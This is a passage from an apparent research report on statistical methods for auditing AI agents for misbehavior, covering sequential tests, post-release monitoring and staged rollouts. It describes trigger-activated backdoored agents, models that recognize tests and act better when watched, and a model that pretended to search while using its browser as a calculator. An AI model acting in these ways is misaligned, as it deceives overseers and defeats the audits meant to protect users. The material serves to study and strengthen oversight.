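Irregular's measure of cost per success, which divides the cost of all attempts by the number that succeed, could help auditors choose a length. AISI found that this cost first falls as the token limit rises, because more attempts succeed, and later rises because attempts that won't succeed run for longer. An auditor could likewise calculate the cost per bad run found, and spend most of the budget at the length where it is lowest. This only works once the auditor has found a few bad runs, so it is more useful for measuring a known problem than for concluding that an agent behaves well.

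### Who pays and who decides

The $1 million cost of a false alarm and the $10 million cost of a false clearance usually fall on different people. A false alarm mainly hurts the developer, who loses sales while a good agent goes unused. Much of the harm from a false clearance falls on users and on people who never chose to use the agent.

Suppose the developer bears the whole cost of a false alarm but only a tenth of the harm from a false clearance. Counting only its own losses, it should stop after 80 clean runs, while an auditor who counts everyone's losses would continue to 136. They would also disagree about whether to release the agent if no testing were possible. Releasing it untested carries a total expected loss of $1 million, and holding it back carries $900,000, so the auditor would hold it back. The developer would release it because its own share of the expected loss from release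 is only $100,000. The two can disagree in this way even if both are honest and have the same opinion of the agent.

Auditors have skewed incentives as well. An auditor whose reputation suffers after clearing a bad agent, but who loses nothing when a good one stays off the market, will always want more runs. Chugg and colleagues point out a similar imbalance in drug trials, where continuing an authorized trial may cost the regulator very little while the company still has to treat and monitor the patients.

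The choice of evidence threshold also affects which agents developers submit. Suppose an audit costs a developer $100,000 and a cleared agent will earn it $100 million. With an e-process threshold of 20, an agent with a 5% bad-run rate has up to a 5% chance of passing, which is worth up to $5 million. A developer who knows its agent is bad would still profit from trying. To remove that profit, the auditor has to raise the threshold to 1,000, the ratio of the reward to the cost. An agent would then need 168 clean runs to pass. This calculation doesn't use a prior, which is an advantage because a prior based on past agents would be wrong if an easy audit attracted worse ones.

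Chugg and colleagues also allow rewards to come in stages, as long as the payments, each divided by the evidence level needed to earn it, add up to no more than the entry cost. For example, the developer could earn $10 million from a limited release at an evidence level of 200, and a further $100 million from a full release at 2,000. Each payment divided by its evidence level is $50,000, so the two add up to the $100,000 entry cost. If every run is clean, the limited release comes after 129 runs and the full release after 185.

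It also matters who can end the test. If the developer ends it after 40 clean runs because the access period is over, the auditor's 2% still holds. But the developer may have ended it because its private tests found a bad run. Berger and Wolpert limit the stopping rule principle to reasons for stopping that, given the data, don't depend on the unknown rate, and this reason does. The auditor should then treat the early end as evidence against the agent, which is hard to do without knowing why the test ended. A contract can avoid the problem by fixing the access period in advance or by requiring the developer to share the results of its own tests.

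## The case for watching after release

Even with a contract that guarantees a month of access, an auditor can test an agent only in the situations the auditor thinks to set up. Suppose an agent misbehaves only when it shares a folder with another company's agent, and no test includes such a folder. Doing ten times as many runs, or making each run ten times as long, would not reveal the misbehavior. Some researchers therefore argue that no amount of testing before release is enough on its own to judge an agent's behavior, and that evaluators have to keep watching once people are using the agent.

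### Conditions the tests leave out

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves several theorems about an agent that does harm only when a trigger is present. The trigger occurs in a share ε of test cases and in a larger share δ of real use. Srivastava assumes that the agent behaves exactly like a safe one when the trigger is absent, and that the evaluator sees only the agent's inputs and outputs.

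In the first theorem, the evaluator draws m test cases at random and then estimates the average harm in real use, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the trigger adds L to the average harm of a case, then for at least one of the two agents, the safe one or the one with the trigger, the estimate will be wrong on average by at least

(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m

The last factor is the chance that all m tests miss the trigger. If the tests never contain the trigger, ε is zero and the factor is 1, so running more tests doesn't reduce the error.

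If the trigger occurs in one test in 1,000, then by Srivastava's formula an evaluator needs 1,000 tests on average to see it, and 2,996 to have a 95% chance of seeing it. The fixed test of 181 runs would miss it 83% of the time. If the same trigger is present in half of real use and always leads to the worst outcome, the evaluator's estimate of the harm will be off by at least 10 percentage points on average. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that was rarely tested in snow but whose owner drives in snow on nearly every trip.

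Choosing the tests cleverly doesn't always help. In the second theorem, the trigger is scattered among the inputs as if at random, so m tests find it with a probability of at most mε, whatever the evaluator has learned from earlier tests. The guaranteed error is much smaller here, because a trigger scattered this way is on average as rare in use as in testing. The third theorem uses cryptography to construct a trigger that anyone with a secret key can set off every time, but an evaluator without the key has practically no chance of finding. This theorem relies on standard but unproven assumptions, and it doesn't hold if the evaluator can compute the function the agent uses to check for the trigger.

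Srivastava constructed these worst-case agents to be hard to catch, and notes that the theorems don't show that ordinary trained models behave like them. A real agent that cheats in one situation may well cheat in similar ones, which would give the auditor more chances to notice. In a related result, *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that a stricter test cannot by itself limit what happens after observation ends.

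### When the agent recognizes the test

If an agent behaves well only when it recognizes a test, an unrealistic test won't reveal its bad behavior. Most tests are easy to recognize. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) gave a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 records of the model's work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copy labelled 98.9% to 100% of the test records as tests, depending on the type of test, but only 5.38% of the real conversations. It relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

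In tests for scheming and for cheating on tasks, GPT-5.2 reasoned about the oversight process in 62% to 76% of records, compared with 0.12% in real use. Other models may recognize tests without writing about it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could partly separate test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of each of six models. The classifier scored above 0.7 for every model, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

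Recognizing a test matters only if it changes what the agent does, and the evidence on that is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. Two other open-weight models showed a difference in the same direction. But these are correlations, and the episodes that looked most like tests may also have had the most obvious dangers. The paper concludes that awareness did not systematically influence outcomes. In one episode, a model considered that the correct answer in a test might be to refuse, decided that it was probably expected to pour the liquid, and poured it.

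Some framings make a model look worse. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open-weight models, found that outright refusals fell by 5.8 percentage points when a request was presented as hypothetical. Of the 140 framing effects it measured on harmful requests, 21 were statistically significant, and compliance rose by up to 30 points. If the study used the usual 5% threshold, chance would have produced about seven significant results. Some models therefore probably respond to framing, but most of the effects were too small or uncertain to detect.

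Even a moderate effect would undermine the auditor's test. If an agent misbehaves in 5% of its real runs, and recognizing a test lowers that rate by the proportion *SayDo* reports, the auditor will see a rate of about 3.1%. The agent will then pass the 181-run test 34% of the time, compared with 4.9% for an agent that misbehaves at the 5% rate in both tests and real runs. A longer test would measure the 3.1% more precisely without revealing the rate in real runs.

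### Bringing real use into the test

Williams and colleagues describe a kind of misbehavior that first appeared while GPT-5.1 was in use. The model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. OpenAI has also reported that its usual tests missed some unwanted actions by a model built for long tasks.

To catch such behavior sooner, Williams and colleagues simulate a release. They take real conversations with the previous model, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. They then search the replies for misbehavior. An automated search would have found the calculator trick before GPT-5.1 came out. GPT-5.2 also rarely showed signs of recognizing a test in these simulations, at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use.

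When the rate of a type of misbehavior rose by at least half or fell by at least a third between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For the types that OpenAI also tests with deliberately difficult prompts, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those prompts. But the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The largest error was for the calculator trick, which was 21 times as common as predicted. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments.

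Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their actions change files and reach other systems. The team used about 120,000 records of employees' coding work and had a second model simulate the tools, with access to the original code and past tool responses. When another model compared a real continuation with a simulated one, it identified the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

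Outside auditors don't have a company's private conversations. When the forecasts used a public collection from 2023 and 2024, they were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's own recent data. Even the private data has gaps, because it shows how people used the last model and can't include uses that only the new one makes possible. A simulation of 1 million conversations would also have a 90% chance of missing a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million.

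### Has the agent changed?

After release, the evidence comes from real work, so the agent can behave well for the auditor and differently for customers only if it can tell which customers' runs the auditor is checking. The statistical question also changes, and Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that monitors should test whether a system's behavior has shifted, because companies update models, users bring new kinds of work, and the system's tools and documents change.

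The sequential test from earlier reacts too slowly to such a shift. After 1,000 runs of an agent with a 1% bad-run rate, the evidence E would typically have fallen to about one 55-billionth. If the rate then rose to 5%, E would need about 670 more runs to reach 20, because the new bad runs would first have to outweigh the long good record.

Change detection prevents a good record from building up in this way. The CUSUM procedure, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, updates the evidence after each run by

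Mₙ = Lₙ × max(Mₙ₋₁, 1)

where Lₙ is 5 if the run was bad and about 0.96 if it was clean, as before. In betting terms, if the gambler has less than a dollar, someone tops them up to a dollar before the next bet. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure uses

Mₙ = Lₙ × (Mₙ₋₁ + 1)

Here a new gambler arrives with a dollar before each run, and M is the gamblers' total wealth. Those who arrived just before the change have lost little, so their bets can pay off quickly.

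*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) generalizes both procedures. An e-detector is a running measure of evidence. If nothing has changed, its expected value whenever one stops is at most the expected number of runs so far. Shiryaev–Roberts meets this condition because each run brings in one dollar and fair bets don't increase the total on average. So if the alarm sounds when M reaches 1,000, a false alarm takes at least 1,000 runs on average.

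This guarantee is weaker than the earlier test's, which by Ville's inequality had at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. A monitor with no end date will normally raise a false alarm eventually, so its designer controls how often that happens. Shin and colleagues note that the designer can instead limit the total chance of a false alarm, but then the later a change comes, the longer the monitor takes to detect it.

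They also give a limit on the average delay between a change and the alarm, in the worst case:

log(c)/D + V/D² + 1

Here c is the alarm threshold, D is the average amount that one run adds to the logarithm of the evidence after the change, and V is the variance of that amount. For a change from 1% to 5%, D is 0.0413 and V is 0.129. With a threshold of 1,000, the three terms are 167, 76 and 1, so the average delay is at most 244 runs. In this case the last bad run can raise the evidence to at most 5 times the threshold, which gives a tighter limit of log(5,000) divided by 0.0413, or 206 runs, about ten of them bad.

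A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but lengthens the delay. The second column uses the tighter limit:

| Average runs between false alarms, at least | Average delay after a change from 1% to 5%, at most about |
|---|---|
| 100 | 151 runs |
| 1,000 | 206 runs |
| 10,000 | 262 runs |
| 1,000,000 | 374 runs |

Each tenfold reduction in false alarms adds only about 56 runs of delay, which is worthwhile for a busy service. If an agent does 10,000 runs a day, the last row means no more than one false alarm every 100 days on average, and a delay of less than an hour. But if 100 customers each give the agent month-long jobs, even 206 runs take about two months.

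The calculation assumes that someone recognizes every bad run. Usually another model has to grade the runs, and that model can change too. *Who Drifted* (2026) compared ways to detect such changes. A rolling z-test, which the paper calls the industry default, raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams in one dataset and 67% in the other. An e-process raised false alarms on about 3% of unchanged streams and detected 83% to 100% of the real changes.

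An auditor also has to know what to look for. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, use a monitor that learns this as data arrive. Before each new observation, the monitor estimates from past data which feature has become more common, then compares that feature in the new observation with its average in a reference set from before any change. The limit on false alarms strictly holds only as the reference set grows very large, but 30 examples were enough in their experiments.

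The researchers tested the method on clinical notes that an AI system had drafted at a hospital, from 60 days before and after a known model update. Adaptive monitors detected the update substantially faster than monitors with a fixed target. The new notes were more concise and better organized, so the alarm had detected an improvement, and someone still has to judge whether a change is harmful.

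A monitor that detects only change can also miss an agent that misbehaved from the start. If the auditor uses the agent's first weeks after release as the baseline, a steady 5% rate of misbehavior will look normal. Setting the baseline at the tolerated rate of 1% avoids this, because the 5% rate then counts as a change that happened before the first run.

### Releasing in stages

Software companies have long used the first days of a release as a test. In a canary test, a small random group of users gets the new version while a similar group gets a copy of the old one. If the new version does worse, the company withdraws it before most people have seen it. Both groups experience the same holidays, outages and news events, so these can't explain a difference between them.

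Netflix first used fixed-sample tests to check new software releases. According to Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, developers kept rerunning these tests to catch problems early, which raised the number of false alarms. Waiting for the planned end of a test would have let a serious fault go on harming users. Netflix therefore developed sequential tests that stay valid however often developers check the results. A second stopping rule ends the test once any remaining difference is too small to matter, so that a good release isn't tested indefinitely.

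Lindon and colleagues also compare more than averages. Netflix, for example, measures how long a video takes to start after a viewer presses play. A new version could leave the average unchanged while making a few viewers wait much longer, which the engineers consider a severe fault. Similarly, an agent with a low average severity score could still be doing serious damage in a few runs.

A staged release repeats this test with more and more users. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes an example from Uber in which a feature reaches 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and then 100% of users, with one day for each stage. A sequential test runs throughout, and a bad result stops the expansion. In Uber's data, treating all sessions as independent produced too many false alarms, because one person's sessions resemble each other. An auditor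 who treats many runs from the same customer as independent will have the same problem.

Releasing an agent in stages helps most when the company is slow to respond to problems. If an agent would do 100,000 runs a day at full release, 5% of them bad, and the company needs a day to confirm the problem and withdraw the agent, then the agent would do 50 bad runs in that day at the 1% stage and 5,000 at full release. If the company could check runs and withdraw the agent instantly, the stage would matter much less, because the sequential test would need about 80 runs on average at either level of release.

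A schedule that suits common faults can be too fast for rare ones. With one-day stages like Uber's, the agent would do 76,000 runs before the final stage, when everyone has it. A behavior that occurs once in 100,000 runs would have a 47% chance of not appearing before that stage.

### Judging decisions without an answer key

Once an agent is in use, it is often unclear whether a particular decision was good. If an agent changes a website to keep visitors interested, the company has no correct answer to check the change against, so it can only compare visitors who saw the change with visitors who did not. The result may be inconclusive.

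*Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (Cho, Lindon and Kallus, 2026) uses e-values to judge the agent anyway. An e-value is a single measurement of the evidence that an e-process tracks over time. For each decision, the method collects evidence against the claim that it was right and, separately, against the claim that it was wrong. It combines these into upper and lower limits on the agent's overall quality, such as the share of its decisions that were right.

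In the simplest case, the agent makes a fixed number of decisions, and each has one e-value e against the claim that it was right. One valid upper estimate of the share of right decisions is the average of max(2 − e, 0). A decision with no evidence either way has an e-value of 1 and counts as one right decision, while a decision with an e-value of 2 or more counts as zero. If four of ten decisions have e-values above 2 and the other six have e-values of 1, the estimate is 60%. The estimate can be too low in a single case, but on average it is at least as high as the true share.

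The full method allows each decision to depend on the results of earlier ones, and it remains valid even if someone stops the agent because the data suggest harm. But it can detect only effects that are measured. It can show that an agent's changes drove visitors away, but not that the agent leaked a secret if no measurement reflects the leak.

In a 2026 article in *ERCIM News*, Lindon writes that companies may also track hundreds of measurements in one canary test, so some will look bad by chance. Methods based on e-values can limit the share of alarms that are false, even when the measurements depend on one another in unknown ways.

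### Harm before the alarm

The main objection to monitoring after release is that a monitor can raise an alarm only after something has gone wrong. This is true even within a single answer. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) studied detectors of the moment when a model starts to make things up. In the cases it caught, the best detector needed 11 to 13 tokens to raise an alarm, by which time a reader may already have seen a false statement. Faster detection doesn't help if an agent's first bad act is irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a database or emailing confidential records to a stranger.

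Defenders of monitoring reply that companies can limit how many people and systems the agent can affect. A company can start with few users and few permissions, for instance by letting the agent work on copies of files or draft emails that a person has to send. It can then add permissions as the agent completes more runs without problems. This reduces the harm from most faults, but some harms don't depend on the number of users, since one agent with access to a power grid could do more damage than a million that can only edit documents.

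The other reply is that the developer can withdraw the agent. In Uber's system, that means turning a feature off for everyone, which restores the old version. Xie lists milder responses to an alarm, such as recalibrating the system, sending its work to a human reviewer or suspending one feature. But withdrawal costs the developer money, and a developer that bears only part of the harm will be tempted to wait for more evidence. An agreement made before release could specify the alarm threshold, the response and who can order it.

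Withdrawal also requires control over the agent. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall a model whose weights people have downloaded. The company can use monitoring of such a model to warn users and guide the next release, but it has to decide whether to publish the weights based on tests done beforehand.

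## How stopping rules performed in audits of AI systems

In the running example, the sequential test needs a calculated average of 80 to 114 runs, while the fixed test needs 181. Researchers have also tried sequential tests on AI systems, counting each finished answer, game or run as one piece of evidence. The exact versions mostly stayed within their error limits, and they saved a lot of testing when the differences were large. Finding a system at fault early was much easier than clearing one early.

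### Error rates at the poker table

Poker is a good test case because luck can hide skill for thousands of hands, and each hand costs money. The poker program Libratus played 120,000 hands against professionals over 20 days because the organizers had fixed that number in advance. Li, Chen and Huang (2026), in *AV-AIVAT*, used 71,439 recorded hands from 15 AI configurations to see what happens when evaluators stop early. They shifted the results so that no agent had a real advantage, then drew 2,000 simulated series of 5,000 hands each.

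An evaluator who checked an ordinary 95% interval after every hand from the 30th onwards, and stopped as soon as it excluded zero, would have wrongly reported an advantage or disadvantage in 61% of the series. Half of these false findings came within 59 hands. An exact confidence sequence, whose guarantee holds for any number of hands, produced no false findings. An approximate confidence sequence, whose guarantee holds only as the number of hands grows very large, produced false findings in 10.4% of the series, about twice the intended 5%.

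Evaluators may still want the approximate version because it can be much faster. Li and colleagues used a method called AIVAT to remove much of the luck from the results. After each random event, such as the deal of a card, AIVAT estimates how much better or worse the outcome was than the average of all possible outcomes, and adjusts the score to cancel the difference. An agent that wins 20 chips after getting a card worth 15 chips more than average gets credit for 5. These corrections average to zero if the evaluator fixes the value estimates before the hand begins. They reduced the variance of the results by a median factor of 54.

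The approximate method then needed 74 times fewer hands to measure an agent's winnings to within one big blind (a standard compulsory bet) per hand. The exact method needed only 1.37 times fewer, because it has to allow for the largest possible result. After t hands, its interval can't be narrower than

±4B × log(2/α) / t

where B is the most that one hand can win or lose. With B at 200 big blinds and α at 5%, a precision of ±1 takes at least 2,952 hands, however little luck remains in the results. Even this version isn't strictly exact here, since nobody has proved that the corrected results always stay within 200.

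The approximate method would be dangerous in an audit for rare misbehavior. It bases the width of its interval on the variation in the results so far, and clean runs don't vary. After 30 clean runs, it would estimate the agent's bad-run rate at exactly 0%, with no margin of error, even though an agent that misbehaves in 5% of runs has a 21% chance of producing 30 clean runs. The same weakness may explain another check on the poker data, where the method's error rate averaged about 1.8% on the raw results and 12.4% on the corrected ones, probably because most corrected results are small and the method doesn't allow for an occasional large one. An auditor who counts bad runs should therefore use an exact test, such as the likelihood ratio.

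Li and colleagues also recommend that evaluators publish their stopping rule and every result up to the stopping point, so that others can check an early verdict without playing more games. In their simulation, recalculating the exact confidence sequence at the claimed stopping point overturned all 1,227 false findings, and the approximate sequence overturned all but one. But a failed check doesn't prove that a claim is false. When the researchers gave the agents a real advantage of 0.2 big blinds per hand, the approximate sequence confirmed only 7% of the claims at the impatient evaluator's stopping point. When play continued, it detected the advantage every time, typically after 173 hands.

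### How much testing they saved

A reported saving depends heavily on what it is compared with. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, a paper from IBM, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) used existing answers from 206 models to about 14,400 questions about images. They checked the results at intervals using Pocock's method, which applies the same stricter threshold at every check. Stopping once a model's score was known to within 2.5 percentage points saved 80% of the questions. Requiring 2 points saved about 70%, and requiring 1.5 points saved about half.

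These savings are relative to asking every question. An evaluator who knew beforehand that ±2.5 points was enough could have set the sample size at a fifth of the questions and done about as well, or slightly better, because a fixed-size test gets more precision from the same data. With the sequential test, evaluators don't have to guess how many questions that precision will take.

An IBM study compared 1,000 pairs of models from the top 50. A fixed sample of 1,200 questions was enough to identify the better model in 55% of pairs, while a sequential test identified it in 76%. But the sequential test could continue through the whole benchmark, so its advantage came from using more data when the models were close. Pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically used every question without showing which model was better. Pairs more than 2 points apart usually needed at most 40% of the questions.

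Tests of closely matched models finished much sooner when Arviv and colleagues added a verdict of equivalence for models within 2 points of each other. The auditor in the running example makes a similar concession by setting no error limits for agents with rates between 1% and 5%.

Bhardwaj, an independent researcher, tested whether a change to an agent had made it worse. The experiments covered five models and three kinds of work: e-commerce, customer support and code generation. A test with a fixed number of runs needs about 100 per scenario to detect a 10-point fall in the success rate. Wald's sequential test cut the number of runs by 78%, although Bhardwaj puts the usual reduction at about 50%.

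Savings that large are plausible when the agent is far from the borderline. In the running example, the sequential test rejects an agent with a 5% bad-run rate after about 80 runs, 56% fewer than the fixed test requires, and one with a 20% rate after about 13 runs, 93% fewer. For the 20% agent, an auditor using the fixed test could also stop early, at the fifth bad run, after about 25 runs. The sequential test therefore saves the most runs on the worst agents, and an auditor who budgets for the average saving may run out of money on a borderline one.

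Evaluators can also collect more information from each run. Bhardwaj recorded how each agent used its tools, how deeply it reasoned and how it structured its output, and combined these into a behavioral fingerprint. Comparing fingerprints detected 86% of changes in a setting where a pass-or-fail test detected none. A changed fingerprint shows only that the agent works differently, perhaps better, so an auditor could use it to decide which agents to test again but not to fail one.

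Robotics researchers do something similar with partial credit. If a test records only success or failure, a robot that completes 90% of a task and one that never moves both score zero. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, compare two robot controllers by their progress scores, r₁ and r₀, each between 0 and 1. After each pair of trials they multiply the evidence that the new controller is better by

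1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)

where ξ is the size of the bet, chosen from earlier trials. If ξ is 0.5 and the scores are 0.9 and 0.4, the evidence grows by 25%. On datasets with more than 4,500 physical trials and 2,000 simulated ones, this method needed up to 70% fewer trials than fixed-size tests. It needed up to 50% fewer than sequential tests that count only successes. Both figures are best cases.

A safety auditor could give partial credit by scoring the severity of each run, which helps only if misbehavior comes in degrees. For example, an agent might open a file of passwords and close it without using them. The auditor has to set the scale before the test, because otherwise they could easily reinterpret near misses to fit a preferred verdict.

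### Why alarms can come early and clearances cannot

A system can do well on average but badly on one kind of input, and the auditor may not know which kind. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* treats this problem as two competing hypotheses, which the auditor tests at the same time.

The "model's null" is the hypothesis that the system has no failure mode, meaning that its average score reaches a set threshold on every group of inputs that makes up at least a given share of use (5% in the experiments). The "auditor's null" is the hypothesis that the auditor's way of choosing tests will find a failure mode within m observations and then keep drawing from failing groups. Enough evidence against the model's null raises an alarm, and enough evidence against the auditor's null means that the system has passed the audit. For an AI agent, the model's null could be that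 it misbehaves in at most 1% of runs on every type of task that makes up at least 5% of its work.

The two hypotheses can't both be true, so the auditor can test each with a 5% error limit without making either test stricter. But both are false if the system has a failure mode that the auditor's strategy would never find.

The paper proves that no valid test can reliably pass a system before observation m. Suppose a test has at most a 5% chance of passing a system too soon when the auditor would later have found a failure mode. Then, before observation m, it also has at most a 5% chance of passing a system in which the auditor would never have found one.

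The proof considers two systems that give the auditor identical results up to that point. The auditor is about to find a failure mode in the first system but will never find one in the second. Because the test depends only on the results so far, it must treat both systems the same way. If it passed the second more than 5% of the time, it would pass the first just as often and exceed its error limit.

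The auditor can raise an alarm without waiting, because a failure mode that has already been found can't go away. An alarm can also take fewer observations than a pass. If the threshold is 85% accuracy, a wrong answer can multiply the evidence for an alarm by up to 1/0.15, or 6.7, so two wrong answers in a row could be enough to bring it past the required 20. A right answer can multiply the evidence for a pass by at most 1/0.85, or 1.18, so a pass takes at least 19 right answers in a row. The count toward a pass starts only at observation m, where m is the budget. With the researchers' budget of 40, no system can pass before observation 58.

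The sequential test in the running example can clear an agent at run 73 only because it makes the stronger assumption that an agent with a 5% rate misbehaves at that rate from the first run. If the auditor is still looking for the kind of task that triggers misbehavior, clean results so far are weak evidence that later runs will be clean.

### Finding a weak spot

The researchers compared four measures of evidence for the alarm, which differ in how the auditor bets:

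| Measure | Score the auditor bets on | When the betting starts |
|---|---|---|
| LR | Fixed in advance | At the first observation |
| LR-UI | Estimated from earlier observations | At the first observation |
| SR-LR | Fixed in advance | Stake spread over many starting points |
| SR-LR-UI | Estimated from earlier observations | Stake spread over many starting points |

Spreading the stake over the audit helps when the auditor needs time to find the weak spot, because some money is still left to bet once the auditor finds it. This method is like the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure for monitoring after release, except that all the gamblers share one dollar instead of bringing a dollar each. Sharing one dollar keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at or below 5%.

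One experiment used 448 difficult science questions and simulated whether a model answered them correctly. The simulated model was at least 85% accurate in biology and physics. In chemistry, its accuracy was 25% to 40% in the most severe version and 60% to 77% in the mildest. An automated auditor, which wasn't given the subject of each question, used the question's text to predict whether the model would get it wrong. The auditor checked one answer at a time, up to 250, and updated its predictions after each.

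This auditor found the weakness much more often than one that sampled evenly from known groups of questions, and SR-LR-UI found it most often of the four measures. The auditors with fixed sampling plans often passed the faulty model. An auditor who knew about the weakness from the start needed only 15 to 25 answers. No method reported a weakness when the model didn't have one.

The other experiment used a real system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as their housing and drug use, from hospital notes. Human experts had labelled 81 notes in 28 categories, which gave 2,268 answers to compare. The system agreed with the experts 88% of the time, above the auditor's threshold of 83%, so it would have passed a test of its average accuracy. But it fell below the threshold in 11 categories. When identifying high-priority patients, it agreed with the experts only 58% of the time.

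The adaptive auditor began with 20 random answers and could check up to 400. It learned to concentrate on the weak categories, with a correlation of −0.84 between a category's accuracy and how often the auditor chose it. SR-LR-UI again detected the problem most often, and with the fewest answers, apart from an auditor who already knew which categories were weak.

Knowing which task to test could help just as much in an audit for misbehavior. The agent described earlier misbehaves in 90% of attempts at one of 18 tasks and never at the others, which averages to 5%. An auditor who draws tasks at random needs about 80 runs on average to reach a verdict, while one who suspects the right task and tests it will usually need two.

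Learning where to look is harder when bad runs are rare, because the automated auditor learns from mistakes. The hospital system typically made two or three in 20 answers. An agent with a 5% bad-run rate often has no bad runs in the first 20, so the auditor has nothing to learn from.

### When random choice does better

Choosing tests adaptively is less reliable when the goal is to measure an average. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) presents a method that uses older models' results to predict how a new model will do on each question, then picks the most informative questions. In the paper's experiments, the method needed up to about five times fewer questions than alternatives such as random selection to produce an equally narrow confidence interval. The interval is valid only if the evaluator sets the number of questions in advance.

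*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) combined the same kind of predictions with confidence sequences, so that an evaluator could stop at any time. On some of its synthetic datasets, picking questions uniformly at random worked better than the paper's more elaborate selection rules.

Choosing questions adaptively can slow the growth of the evidence for two reasons. The predictions it relies on can be wrong. It may also pick some questions very rarely, and their answers then need a large weight to keep the average correct. If an evaluator picks uniformly from 1,000 questions, each answer has a weight of 1, but a question with a 1-in-100,000 chance of selection has a weight of 100. In the betting version of the method, the gambler must then keep every bet small enough to survive an unfavorable answer to that one question. The largest safe bet against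 an average of 50% falls from 0.67 to 0.01, so the evidence builds up far more slowly.

An auditor who wants to know an agent's overall bad-run rate should draw tasks at random, unless they can predict well which tasks provoke misbehavior. An auditor searching for a weak spot should choose tasks adaptively, but can't simply count those runs toward the overall rate, because they overrepresent the tasks that looked worst.

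### Searching for behavior nobody has defined

Auditors may test many suspicions about an agent and report the ones that seem to hold. Suppose an auditor tests 100 suspicions, of which five are true, and each false one has a 5% chance of appearing to hold. Even if the auditor confirms all five true suspicions, almost five of the 95 false ones will also appear to hold on average, so about half of the reported findings will be wrong. Statisticians call the expected share of reported findings that are false the false discovery rate.

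*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) measured the false discovery rate of AI systems that search for patterns in other models' behavior. One search was for dishes whose recipes a model writes at greater length in French than in English, and another was for cases where an image model draws too many cats of a certain color. The researchers checked each reported pattern with 100 new queries.

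Without statistical safeguards, the search methods had false discovery rates of about 0.4 to 0.95. Asking the model about its own behavior gave a rate of 0.93 on the text tasks. An investigator agent that kept a research log had a rate of 0.27 on the same tasks, but about half of its findings on the image tasks were false.

The team then split the queries in half, used one half to search and the other to test the findings on new data, and applied a procedure called eBH. The auditor sets a maximum number of hypotheses, K, and a target rate, α. The procedure keeps the k strongest findings, for the largest k at which each of them has evidence of at least

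K / (αk)

If K is 100 and α is 10%, a single finding needs evidence of 1,000, but if ten findings pass together, each needs only 100. This rule reduced the false discovery rate to around the 10% target. With the same number of queries, it also lost 36% of the true discoveries on average.

Part of that loss comes from having to choose K in advance. DISCO, the team's own method, instead uses the number of hypotheses the search actually tested. If that number is 20, a single finding needs evidence of about 200 instead of 1,000. To limit the results' influence on how many hypotheses the search tests, DISCO's standard form shows the agent choosing the next hypothesis only a rough range for the evidence so far, never the model's outputs. The agent must also drop a hypothesis after a set number of rounds, or once the evidence for it is very strong.

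DISCO found about seven true patterns per search, while a similar method that fixed K in advance found a little over four. At most about 1% of DISCO's findings were false. Madras and colleagues estimate that DISCO's guarantee applies to about 97% of searches.

Testing each hypothesis against its own e-process threshold, without correcting for the number of hypotheses, did almost as well on these tasks. But it accepted too many false patterns in a simulation where true ones were rare. Serious misbehavior should also be rare, so a safety audit probably resembles the simulation more than these tasks. An auditor who would rather follow ten false leads than miss one danger could still reasonably search with few restrictions, then confirm each lead with new runs before reporting it.

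### A trial on concerning behavior

Most of these trials measured accuracy or skill. The models answered questions, played poker, controlled robots and extracted facts from hospital notes. DISCO's searches concerned harmless behavior, such as the length of recipes. None of the trials was designed to distinguish a 1% rate of bad runs from a 5% rate, and much of the evidence came from single answers or poker hands, which take far less time than an agent's day of work.

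To test a stopping rule on concerning behavior, researchers would need agents whose rate of bad runs they already know. They could build agents that misbehave at a chosen rate, or measure an ordinary agent over many runs. Measuring a 1% rate to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,500 runs, or $95,000 at the $10 per run that AISI's hacking tests cost on average. The trial itself would then cost little, because researchers could draw thousands of simulated audits from the recorded runs, much as Li and colleagues reshuffled each agent's recorded hands 200 times to see when a test would stop. Researchers should keep repeated attempts at the same task together when drawing these audits. Otherwise the runs would appear more independent than they are, and the error rates would appear too low.

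The labels would have to be much more accurate than in a test of skill. If a grader wrongly flags one clean run in 100, an agent with a 1% bad-run rate will appear to have a rate of 2%. The agent would then fail the fixed test 29% of the time instead of 3.6%. The same grading error would barely change the result for a model that gets 88% of its answers right.

The trial should also include agents that misbehave only on certain tasks, or only late in a run. A stopping rule that stays within its error limits on agents that misbehave at a steady rate may still wrongly judge these agents safe. The recorded runs would need to be long enough to include the late misbehavior.

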